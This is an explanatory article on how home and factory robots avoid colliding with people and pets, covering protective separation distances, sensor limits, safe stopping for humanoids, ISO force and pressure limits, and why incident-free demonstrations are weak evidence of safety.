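# How robots that share homes and factories with people avoid collisions while carrying out requests, and how this is verified

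## What can go wrong when a robot and people share a room?

An assistive robot does physical tasks for a person, such as fetching a drink, clearing a table or helping with a coat. Standards class it as a service robot when it works outside industry and medicine. Some have a wheeled base with an arm on top, and others are humanoids, with a head, two arms and usually two legs. Most industrial robots work behind a fence, but an assistive robot moves in a shared workspace, where the robot and people or animals can be within reach of each other while the robot moves.

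Engineers who build such a robot have to make it useful and keep it from hurting anyone. These aims conflict because the robot has to move to bring someone lunch, and when it moves it could hit the dog. The engineers also have to show that the robot will behave as intended in somebody's kitchen before it goes there.

### From a spoken request to a movement

The robot works in a loop. Cameras, laser scanners and sensors in the joints take measurements, and software turns these into an estimate of where the robot is and what is around it. A planner picks a goal and a path, and a controller converts the path into motor commands. As the robot moves and the scene changes, the sensors measure again.

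A spoken request enters at the planning stage, where software turns the words into a goal. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's humanoid control system, in which two more layers separate this stage from the motors. The top layer processes the scene and the language and can set goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, but it doesn't plan footsteps or coordinate the arms with the legs. A middle layer turns each goal into target positions for all the joints. The bottom layer drives the motors towards those targets at least about a thousand times a second.

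The request shapes what the robot tries to do, while the layers below largely determine whether its elbow hits someone on the way. Errors can occur at any stage. The software may transcribe "clean" as "clear". A scanner may miss a black dog under a table, or the planner may use a picture of the room that is half a second old. The arm can overshoot even when the picture and the plan are good.

### A flat, a person and a small dog

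*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) describes a simulated flat where TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, looks after a person with limited mobility. The robot responds to four requests: bring food to the table, clear the table, check the fridge door and check the taps at the sink. For each request, the program runs a sequence of ready-made movements such as "go to fridge" or "open the gripper". The robot stays where it is if the person asks for anything else. After finishing a task, it drives to a recharging spot and waits. The researchers assumed that the person would ask for no more than three feasible tasks in ten minutes.

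A small dog also lives in the flat. To avoid dangerous collisions with it, the program reads the laser scanner and stops the robot if any object comes within 20 cm. The program has 265 executable lines of code, which is tiny by commercial standards. The flat, the person and the dog are simulated, but the control code is the kind that would run on the physical robot.

The researchers wrote down four requirements for the robot:

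1. If it takes food from the fridge, it eventually brings the food to the table.
2. If it has nothing to do, it goes to the recharging spot or stays there.
3. It moves at less than 0.25 metres per second.
4. It does not stand still for long anywhere else.

Of the four requirements, only the speed limit is about safety. The other three are about completing the task, and none of the four mentions the dog. The program includes the 20 cm rule, but there is no matching requirement that the robot must never hit an animal. A collision therefore shows up indirectly, for example when the food never arrives.

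At 0.25 metres per second, the robot takes 0.8 seconds to cover 20 cm, which is probably enough time to detect a chair and brake, but a dog trotting at 2 metres per second covers that distance in 0.1 seconds.

### Hazard, risk and the ways to get hurt

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a bowl of hot soup in a robot's gripper. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on how often someone is near the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether the person can get out of the way. The soup poses little risk in an empty kitchen, but much more over the lap of someone who cannot push their chair back. This matters particularly for assistive robots, because many people who use them have difficulty moving out of the way, and often want the robot for that reason.

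The most obvious physical hazard is impact. For example, a robot's arm might swing away from a fridge just as a person leans forward, so that the gripper hits the person's cheekbone.

Clamping is different because the body part cannot move away. A hand may be on the edge of the table when the arm comes down, or a paw may be in the fridge door. The robot's fingers can also clamp. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) lists a bending force of 45 newtons for the fingers of NEO, a home humanoid. That is roughly the weight of a 4.5 kg bag. Araiza-Illan and colleagues dealt with this hazard in a second scenario, in which a robot called BERT2 hands table legs to a person assembling the table. One of the scenario's safety requirements is that the robot must not close its hand when the person is too close.

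A person can trip over a robot that isn't moving. If TIAGo has correctly stopped 20 cm behind someone at the sink, for example, that person could step back and trip over it.

A robot can also fall over. In the simulated flat, a collision with the dog topples TIAGo, and it does not get up again. A humanoid is more likely to fall, since most two-legged robots need working motors to stay upright. Cutting the power, the usual emergency response for a machine, can make a humanoid fall on anyone next to it.

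Finally there is whatever the robot is carrying. If the base brakes hard, the soup keeps going.

Stopping causes or worsens several of these hazards. Factory engineers can usually treat a motionless robot as safe. That is also true most of the time in a flat, but a robot that stops in a dark hallway while holding a hot pan is still a problem, and so is one that leaves a person without food for an afternoon because it has stopped.

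### Why a home is harder than a factory

Robots have worked near people in factories for decades. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Factories have several safety advantages. The people are adults trained by their employer, and the benches stay in place. Someone has listed the hazards of each robot's work cell and decided where the barriers go, and someone can repeat the process if the layout changes.

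Even in factories, companies tend to keep new kinds of robot apart from people. In 2025, BMW ran a ten-month pilot with Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours. Salvador notes that BMW's account of the pilot also describes extra safety barriers and partitions. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that the robot can place parts for welding, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave around a toddler.

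Homes have toddlers, frail people, visitors and pets, none of whom have been trained to stay safe around a robot. A child may treat the robot as a toy, and an older person may grab its arm for balance. Nobody inspects each living room before the robot arrives, so the manufacturer has to anticipate the conditions in all of them. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from the robot's developer, Figure, describes living rooms as less structured than commercial settings, with constant change, unpredictably placed objects and only narrow paths between furniture.

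Simple safety rules work poorly in narrow spaces. A robot 50 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side in an 80 cm doorway, so a rule that it must stay 20 cm from everything would stop it every time. If the designer shrinks the distance to let the robot through, the robot can also come closer to a dog. If the designer tells the software to ignore door frames, the software has to correctly distinguish a door frame from a person leaning on one.

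### What is on sale in late 2026

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. These figures include humanoids for any purpose, not just home helpers.

1X is selling NEO directly to households. According to Salvador, in early October 2026 the company was taking pre-orders at $20,000, or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit, and said that US deliveries would start in 2026. Salvador treats these as company plans and not as evidence that many households have a NEO, which seems right.

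How much of the work NEO does by itself is less clear. 1X says it arrives with "basic autonomy" and that owners can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected operators to steer the robot at first. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described it as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 钟 cites a *WIRED* report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely steered some of the movements in a NEO demonstration video. The term "basic autonomy" is too vague to show what share of its working hours NEO spends under remote control, which would settle the question.

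Collisions can still happen when a person operates the robot remotely. The operator is good at recognising that a heap on the rug is a sleeping dog, but sees the room through the robot's cameras and over a network. With a delay of three tenths of a second, a dog trotting at 2 metres per second moves 60 cm before the operator sees it move, so the stop rule still has to run on the robot.

The best recent data on autonomous housework come from Figure. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was running its robots there with no new training. The robots, controlled by a neural network called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. In a blind evaluation, they completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A version with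 the same training on the chores, but no pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%.

华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that a living room counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. The robots had practised all three chores, but in other places and with other objects.

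The jump from 9% to 56% is a real advance in getting robots to cope with unfamiliar houses, but it is hard to use as evidence about safety. The total of 183 failures does not separate badly folded towels from trials that someone had to halt before the robot hit something. None of the three chores involves handing an object to a person or working around an animal.

### Why safe demonstrations prove little

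Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are right for the people who will live with the system. For the robot in the flat, verification would include measuring whether it ever exceeds 0.25 metres per second. Validation would include finding out whether that speed is slow enough for a person who has fallen on the floor, and noticing that no requirement on the list covers the dog. Engineers can verify a system in several ways, each with a limitation. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that an automatic search can cover every behaviour of a model of the robot, but someone must then show that the model matches the real code. Testing uses the real code but leaves some behaviours untried.

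Watching the robot do the job many times without hurting anyone is the weakest method of verification and the most popular with the public. Suppose every food delivery has the same small probability *p* of ending in a harmful collision, and deliveries are independent. The chance of *n* deliveries in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* harmless deliveries, an observer can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

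A robot that completes 30 demonstrations without a collision could still collide in as many as one in ten deliveries. A run of 420 would lower that limit to about one in 140. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take around 300,000 deliveries without a harmful collision, which is 82 years for one robot making ten a day. A fleet would finish sooner, but more robots also cause more harm. At one collision per 100,000 deliveries, 82,000 robots making ten deliveries a day would hurt someone about eight times a day.

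Rachman and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most of those would presumably be harmless, such as a missed grasp or a spoon in the wrong drawer, but nobody can tell from the 99% figure how many would cause harm.

The calculation also favors the demonstrator by assuming that the trials resemble real use, although a company filming a demonstration picks the room and can keep pets out of it. It also assumes that the robot stays the same. After a software update that changes how the robot moves, the old runs are weaker evidence about the new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

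### Incidents and injury records

Reports from real use could fill part of this gap. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow clamped a seven-year-old opponent's finger in its gripper and broke the finger. A video from June 2026 shows a robot made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree kicking a child. Such cases show that the hazards are real and that children get close to robots in ways that designers may not have planned for. To work out how often such incidents happen, an investigator would need to know whether software or a person was steering, how fast the limb was moving, and how many hours similar robots had spent near children without incident.

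Official accident statistics are of limited help here. Workplace authorities collect reports of injuries to workers, so their records contain some information about industrial robots, fences and maintenance crews. They do not cover people or pets hurt by a household's own robot. Bruises mostly go unreported. Counts of robots sold or installed, such as the five million in factories, do not measure how long people spent within reach of one.

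Research on care robots does not close the gap either. Salvador describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered several types of robot, and Salvador cautions that they do not show that the humanoids now on the market can safely give personal care. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most focus on physical safety, including ways to avoid collisions and handle falls and hardware failures. This literature is about engineering methods and is not a record of how often people get hurt.

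Near misses are the other large omission from accident registers. If TIAGo stops 15 cm from the dog, nobody is hurt and the stop goes unregistered, but we could learn more about the 20 cm rule from a thousand such stops than from one broken finger. The robot's own logs could provide that information if the manufacturer records the distance at every stop and lets someone outside the company see the data.

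## When must a robot slow down or stop?

TIAGo's 20 cm rule is a crude form of speed and separation monitoring, a safeguard that slows or stops a robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. A safety function triggers this kind of halt, called a protective stop, automatically, whereas an emergency stop needs a person to press a button.

The method comes from factories. ISO, the international standards body, set it out in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. In February 2025, ISO included that content in a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot cells, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. These standards don't cover home robots. The scope of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products, mobile platforms and the lifting of people, among other things. But the calculation works just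 as well in a kitchen, because it depends only on how far everything moves before the robot stops.

The simplest version uses a light curtain, a row of light beams across the open side of a work cell. The robot stops when someone breaks a beam. If sensors measure the person's position continuously, the robot can start again once the person has moved far enough away, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains.

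Measuring distance also allows the robot to slow down before it has to stop. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they reach the red one. The robot can also slow gradually. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two factory cells where a laser scanner covers a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. In their model, the robot's speed falls linearly as a person approaches, from full speed at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field, so the robot moves at half speed when the person is halfway between the two edges.

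A robot also needs a rule for restarting. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell at Siemens where the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop on a control panel. This prevents the robot from starting while someone is still inside. In the flat, the same rule could leave the person without lunch if the robot stopped for the dog and they couldn't reach the panel to restart it.

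### How much distance does the robot need?

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between robot and person at which the robot can still stop in time. Suppose a sensor picks up somebody walking towards the robot. For a short reaction time the robot carries on at its old speed, while the electronics process the signal. Then it brakes. The person keeps walking throughout. The gap has to cover:

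- the person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes
- the robot's travel during its reaction time
- the robot's braking distance
- an intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing field before the sensor registers it
- the sensor's error in locating the person
- the robot's error in locating its own moving parts

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists these terms from the ISO specification. If the person approaches at speed *u* and the robot moves towards them at speed *v*, reacts in time *t* and brakes at a constant rate *a*, the sum is:

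*S* = *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

Here *C* is the intrusion allowance and the two *Z* terms are the position errors. Unless the sensors measure the person's speed, engineers set *u* to 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in another standard, ISO 13855. Ding and colleagues note that the same standard uses 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm.

If a robot in the flat reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² (both illustrative values), then at 0.25 metres per second it travels 5 cm before it starts to brake and about 3 cm while braking. It therefore needs about 8 cm to stop, and the 20 cm rule is ample for a chair. If the dog runs at the robot at 2 metres per second, the dog covers 90 cm in the 0.45 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the gap has to be about 98 cm. The table leaves out the intrusion allowance and the position errors, which increase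 the required gap.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Gap for a still object | Gap for a person walking at 1.6 m/s | Gap for a dog running at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.45 s | 8 cm | 80 cm | 98 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 23 cm | 135 cm | 163 cm |
| 1 m/s | 1.2 s | 70 cm | 262 cm | 310 cm |

With these values, a 20 cm gap is enough only if whatever is approaching moves at less than about 0.26 metres per second, and most dogs heading for food move faster than that.

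Most of the gap comes from the other party's movement, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it covers. Industrial arms need a much smaller gap. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within another 100 milliseconds and 5 cm. Its gap is 23.6 cm before adding the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. The arm's stated top speed of 5 metres per second is hard to reconcile with these figures, since steady braking over 5 cm in 100 milliseconds implies a starting speed of about 1 metre per second. Even at that speed, the arm needs less than a tenth of the home robot's space. The camera-based setup in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), which responds more slowly, needs about 80 cm for a small arm moving at half a metre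 per second.

A home robot could brake harder than 1 m/s², but a tall robot on a narrow base may tip over, and much gentler braking than that spills soup the robot is carrying.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the same formula for the robot's speed, which gives the fastest speed allowed at a measured distance. With the values above and a person walking towards it, the home robot may move at about 1.1 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, 0.77 at 2 metres and 0.34 at 1 metre. Below 32 cm it must not move towards the person at all, because they can cover that distance before the robot begins to brake.

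All this ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time the dog reaches it, so the dog can still run into it. Engineers can prove mathematically that some robots will stop in time.

### What the sensors miss

The calculation is useless if the sensor doesn't detect the dog. A typical safety laser scanner scans one horizontal plane and misses anything entirely above or below it. If the scanner sits 30 cm above the floor, a dachshund can walk under the beam, and a child crawling flat on the rug may do the same. Mounting it at 10 cm would catch the dog's legs, but the scanner would then measure the distance to people's ankles. When someone leans forward to take a plate, their face may be half a metre closer to the gripper than their feet are to the base. The robot's arm also makes the real gap smaller than the measured distance when it reaches out over the plane.

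The intrusion allowance should cover such cases. For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues give it as 8(*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A 30 mm curtain therefore adds 128 mm, because a hand can get some way through before it breaks a beam. For a scanner at ankle height, the allowance would have to be about the length of an outstretched arm, or roughly 70 cm, which would nearly double the 80 cm gap for a walking person.

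A depth camera measures the distance at every pixel, so it can detect a low dog or an overhanging arm if it points the right way and nothing blocks the view. Bajrami and colleagues used one to record where workers stood, and found invalid readings at the edges of objects and on reflective surfaces. Their software replaces these with a valid reading from a nearby pixel. That is fine for mapping where people usually stand, but if the camera were used to trigger a protective stop, the nearby pixel might belong to a wall two metres behind someone's hand. The software also looks for 18 points on a human body, so it can't be expected to detect a dog. These limitations don't endanger the workers in the two cells, because the camera data only informs a proposal for the safety engineer, and the laser scanner still triggers the stops.

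Radar works in the dark and measures speed directly, but it usually locates things less precisely than a laser or a camera. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021), which uses radio signals to locate workers, includes the location error and the detection delay in the separation distance. For the running dog and the slow robot, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 22.5 cm to that distance, and a location error of 30 cm adds 30 cm.

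A contact skin is a pressure-sensitive cover on the robot's body. It works in the dark and at any height the cover reaches, but it responds only once the robot is touching someone. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot in the example would keep pushing another 8 cm. Contact skins are therefore more useful with power and force limiting, the safeguard that allows contact but keeps its force low. Proximity sensors on the arm respond slightly earlier, which helps if the arm stops as quickly as the industrial one above.

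Combining sensors closes some of these gaps, but it doesn't necessarily make the robot react sooner. If only the camera can detect the dog, the robot's reaction time still depends on the camera's delay. At 30 images a second, the rate of the camera in the factory cells, a running dog moves about 7 cm between images.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

A protective stop also has to work when something in the robot has failed. TIAGo's stop rule is part of the same program that drives the robot, so if the program crashes, the rule stops working too. Factory engineers avoid this by giving the safety function its own hardware. ISO 10218-2 sets a default of performance level d for the protective stop, on a scale from a to e for how reliably a safety function must work.

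The usual last step is to cut the power, which works because a fixed arm or a wheeled base without power comes to rest and stays there. Ding and colleagues describe a Siemens reference design in which two monitored switches disconnect the motors. The expected rate of dangerous failures for this pair is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 79,000 years.

A walking humanoid would fall if its power were cut, so its safe state is standing still and balanced. It can hold that state only while its motors, sensors and balancing software all work. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. To find out where the usual methods stop working, they had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain covered the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop signal to the robot over a wireless link.

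Engineers can use existing methods to assess every step until the stop signal leaves the controller. These steps (detection, input and processing) take at most 61 milliseconds. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1 second to reach a standstill, and nobody has certified that part. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, which appears to include the wireless link's measured delay of up to 39 milliseconds. But the link's watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if messages cease, allows up to 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

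The stopping time varies so much partly because the robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but has to put a raised foot down first. Braking too hard can also topple it. The separation distance therefore has to be long enough for the slowest stop.

The researchers cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but by the same reasoning as for harmless demonstrations, 12 successes are still compatible with a fall in about one stop out of five.

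In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to predict whether a stop will succeed. They simulate stops from many moments of a task, record which ones end in a stable stance, and train the network on the results. They then run more simulations around the states where the network makes mistakes. While the robot works, the network estimates the chance that a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the robot stops right away, before it gets into a position from which it can't stop safely. The network covers one known task in one known setting, so it would need new training for every chore in a flat.

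Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, train one stopping controller for each robot, whatever its task. They tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement, and the robot stopped without falling in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped off somewhere between 2 and 3. A home robot would move far more slowly than that, although many of the recordings contain livelier movements than clearing a table.

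The remaining 3.6% amounts to about 6,400 falls. To deal with them, two networks predict whether the robot can still stop upright. Unless both predict that it can, the robot switches its joints to damping, so that they resist movement as it goes down. The networks wrongly predicted an upright stop for 3.89% of the states from which the robot could not stop, and 99.78% of their predictions of an upright stop were correct. If both figures refer to the same set of states, the networks identified only about two thirds of the states from which the robot could have stopped upright, and it would have gone down unnecessarily in the rest.

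That trade-off may be sensible in an empty warehouse aisle, but it is worse beside someone in an armchair, because a falling humanoid can hit anyone within roughly its own height. The separation formula has no term for falls. Ding and colleagues also point out that a learned predictor doesn't provide the failure rate needed for certification. Humanoids still have no equivalent of the two switches.

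### A humanoid that kneels when someone approaches

The American company Agility Robotics has run into these problems with its humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier model, fitted with an external safety controller, would fall if communication failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop, in which Digit comes to rest before the power goes off. Even so, every Digit the company had deployed by then worked behind physical barriers.

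Agility unveiled the next model, Digit 5, in September 2026 for work near people with no barriers between them and the robot. Cameras and an onboard computer monitor the area for people, and the robot responds by moving out of the way, stopping or lowering itself. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of gravity and increases its contact with the floor, so it is less likely to fall if it loses power.

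How well this works is unclear, because the public evidence comes almost entirely from Agility. The most useful numbers would be how long the robot takes to kneel, the distance at which it reliably detects a person, and how often it falls while kneeling, particularly when carrying its maximum load of about 23 kg. If kneeling took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot finished, and a person coming round a corner is often closer than that.

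Agility reports 65,000 operating hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but these are weak evidence of safety near people because they come from earlier models behind barriers. The same article calls legged humanoids less predictable and riskier near people than comparable wheeled robots. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has also added a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a supervisor stop a robot by hand. This is a sensible backup, but it depends on someone noticing the problem in time.

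Better evidence may come soon. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* puts the first deliveries in December 2026 and wider deployment after Agility has collected operational and safety data. Koetsier puts shipping in 2027. A dedicated safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is still in draft.

### Robots that hold a person's weight

A robot may have to keep moving after it detects a hazard. Suppose it is lifting someone from a bed into a wheelchair when a dog runs underneath. If its arms go limp, the person will fall on the dog, and if its joints lock, the person will hang in the air, perhaps in pain, until somebody comes. The safest response is probably to hold still briefly and then lower the person onto the bed or the wheelchair, whichever is closer.

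Factory standards deal with a milder version of this problem. The new ISO 10218 series requires a safe way to stop a robot normally, for example at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that "safe" can mean, for example, that the robot doesn't drop its load. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* also covers power loss and holding a position. Brakes that clamp when the power fails can hold a metal part in the air for hours, but a person can't be left there that long.

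Similar problems arise with much less weight. Someone with poor balance may hold on to the robot's arm as they stand up. If the robot then backs away from an approaching dog, it pulls the person over. The software therefore has to check whether anyone is leaning on the robot before it selects how to stop. A laser scanner can't detect this, but force sensors in the arm could.

### The cost in working time

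Slow robots take longer, even when nobody is in the way. A six-metre trip from the fridge to the table takes 24 seconds at 0.25 metres per second and 6 seconds at 1 metre per second. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

A larger protective field lets the robot move faster, but people who are just walking past stop it more often. A smaller field means fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy arm can brake only so hard before it strains its drive or the part it is holding. Enlarging the field can therefore save or lose time. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

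Bajrami and colleagues therefore recorded people's movements over several shifts and replayed them against different field sizes, counting the stops each would have caused. For one cell, they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Only two companies took part and the underlying data are confidential, so other factories may well see a different gain.

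A robot can save more time by adjusting its safety zone as it moves. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and colleagues, whose controller cut total task time by up to 26.5% against a comparable adaptive method and by up to 60.8% against a fixed version of the ISO rules. These are best cases under idealised sensing. All of these figures compare one safeguard with another, so they don't show how much time the robot loses compared with having no safeguard.

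In the flat, the time lost depends mostly on the dog. If the robot has to assume the dog could charge at any moment, it must stop whenever the dog comes within about a metre, and a dog that follows the food to the table could keep the robot waiting until the soup is cold. If the robot uses the dog's measured speed instead, it can pass much closer to a sleeping dog, but it then has to notice very quickly when the dog wakes up.

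## How hard may a robot touch a person or a pet?

A robot that always stops before contact can't help anyone into a coat, because guiding a sleeve over an elbow requires pushing on the arm. When a robot hands someone a cup, both hold it for a moment and can pull on each other through it. Lifting someone out of bed means bearing their weight. For these tasks, and for collisions that occur despite the stopping rule, engineers use power and force limiting, which keeps the force and pressure of a contact below set limits.

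The robot may still be moving when it touches someone, so it has to move slowly enough for a collision to be tolerable. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most versions of the method assume contact could happen at any moment. This assumption makes the robot move very slowly even when the only person in the flat is in another room. Some controllers therefore use the separation rule when people are far from the robot and switch to contact limits when they are close.

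### Force, pressure and time

Contact is transient when the body part can move away, as when a robot's arm bumps a standing person's shoulder. The shoulder gives way and the force soon drops. If the arm instead clamps a hand against the table, the contact is quasi-static, and the force lasts until the robot backs off. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that introduced the limits, sets separate limits for the first half second of contact and for the time after it. For the back of the hand, these are 280 and 140 newtons, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase.

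Force and pressure have separate limits. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so if a fork and a cushion push equally hard, only the fork is likely to break the skin. According to IBF Solutions, the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

According to *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), the pressure limit is stricter for small contact areas, so the permitted force rises in proportion to the area. Above a certain area, the force limit is stricter and the permitted force stays constant. On the breastbone, the specification allows a clamping pressure of 120 newtons per square centimetre and a force of 140 newtons, so the force limit applies above about 1.2 square centimetres. Engineers rarely know the exact contact area in advance, so they have to check both limits.

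### Where the limits come from

The limits are based on pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* summarises the rule: unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable.

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured when pain begins by pressing a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The volunteers were aged 18 to 66, and included 57 men and 40 metalworkers, according to the project's summary from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body. The tests covered only clamping. The limits for impacts came from literature surveys, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. The impact limits are twice the clamping limits for most of the body, but there is no such increase for the skull and face.

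The limits passed unchanged into Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The new edition applies the term "collaborative" to a whole application and no longer to a robot. This makes sense because a gentle arm becomes dangerous when its gripper holds a knife.

By then there was good evidence that some of the limits were too high. Between 2015 and 2019, Behrens and Pliske's team at Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, tested over 100 volunteers. To test clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer's body until the volunteer moved a switch to report slight pain. To test impacts, a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't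 tense up before the blow.

The team's limits for the breastbone were 90 newtons for clamping and 110 for impact, compared with the standard's 140 and 280 for the chest. The highest clamping force any volunteer accepted before reporting pain was 158 newtons on the breastbone and 110 on the chest muscle, so a robot that clamps someone's chest at the standard's limit would hurt nearly everyone. The gap is even wider for pressure on the jaw muscle, where the team found 30 newtons per square centimetre and the Mainz study had found 110. Behrens and Pliske recommended their own values for future standards and noted that a South Korean study had produced similar results.

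Even these lower limits don't prevent pain for most people. Both research teams followed the convention of setting limits at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so in three quarters of the measurements, pain began at a lower force. It is therefore inaccurate to describe the contact the standard allows as "below the onset of pain". However, pain begins well below the forces that cause severe injury, so a robot that keeps to the standard is unlikely to break a healthy adult's rib.

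### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can indirectly limit the force of a future collision by controlling its speed. Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed from a simple model that treats the moving part of the robot and the body part it hits as two masses with a spring between them, representing the soft tissue.

Suppose a robot part of mass *m*ᵣ moves at speed *v* towards a body part of mass *m*ₕ that is at rest. On contact the spring compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. Compression is greatest when both move at the same speed, and because momentum is conserved, that speed is *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). By then the two masses together have lost kinetic energy equal to ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) is called the reduced mass. The lost energy is in the spring. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes with force *F* holds energy *F*²/(2*k*),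 so at the force limit:

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), which gives *v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

What happens after the moment of greatest compression doesn't matter, because the force has already peaked.

A robot arm with 26 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 15 kg, which the specification estimates as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg for the chest. If the arm hits a person's chest, the reduced mass is therefore 15 × 40/55, or 10.9 kg. If the person can move away, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons, the tissue may absorb 1.57 joules, and the robot may move at up to 0.54 metres per second. At that speed, the robot would push the chest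 in by about 11 mm.

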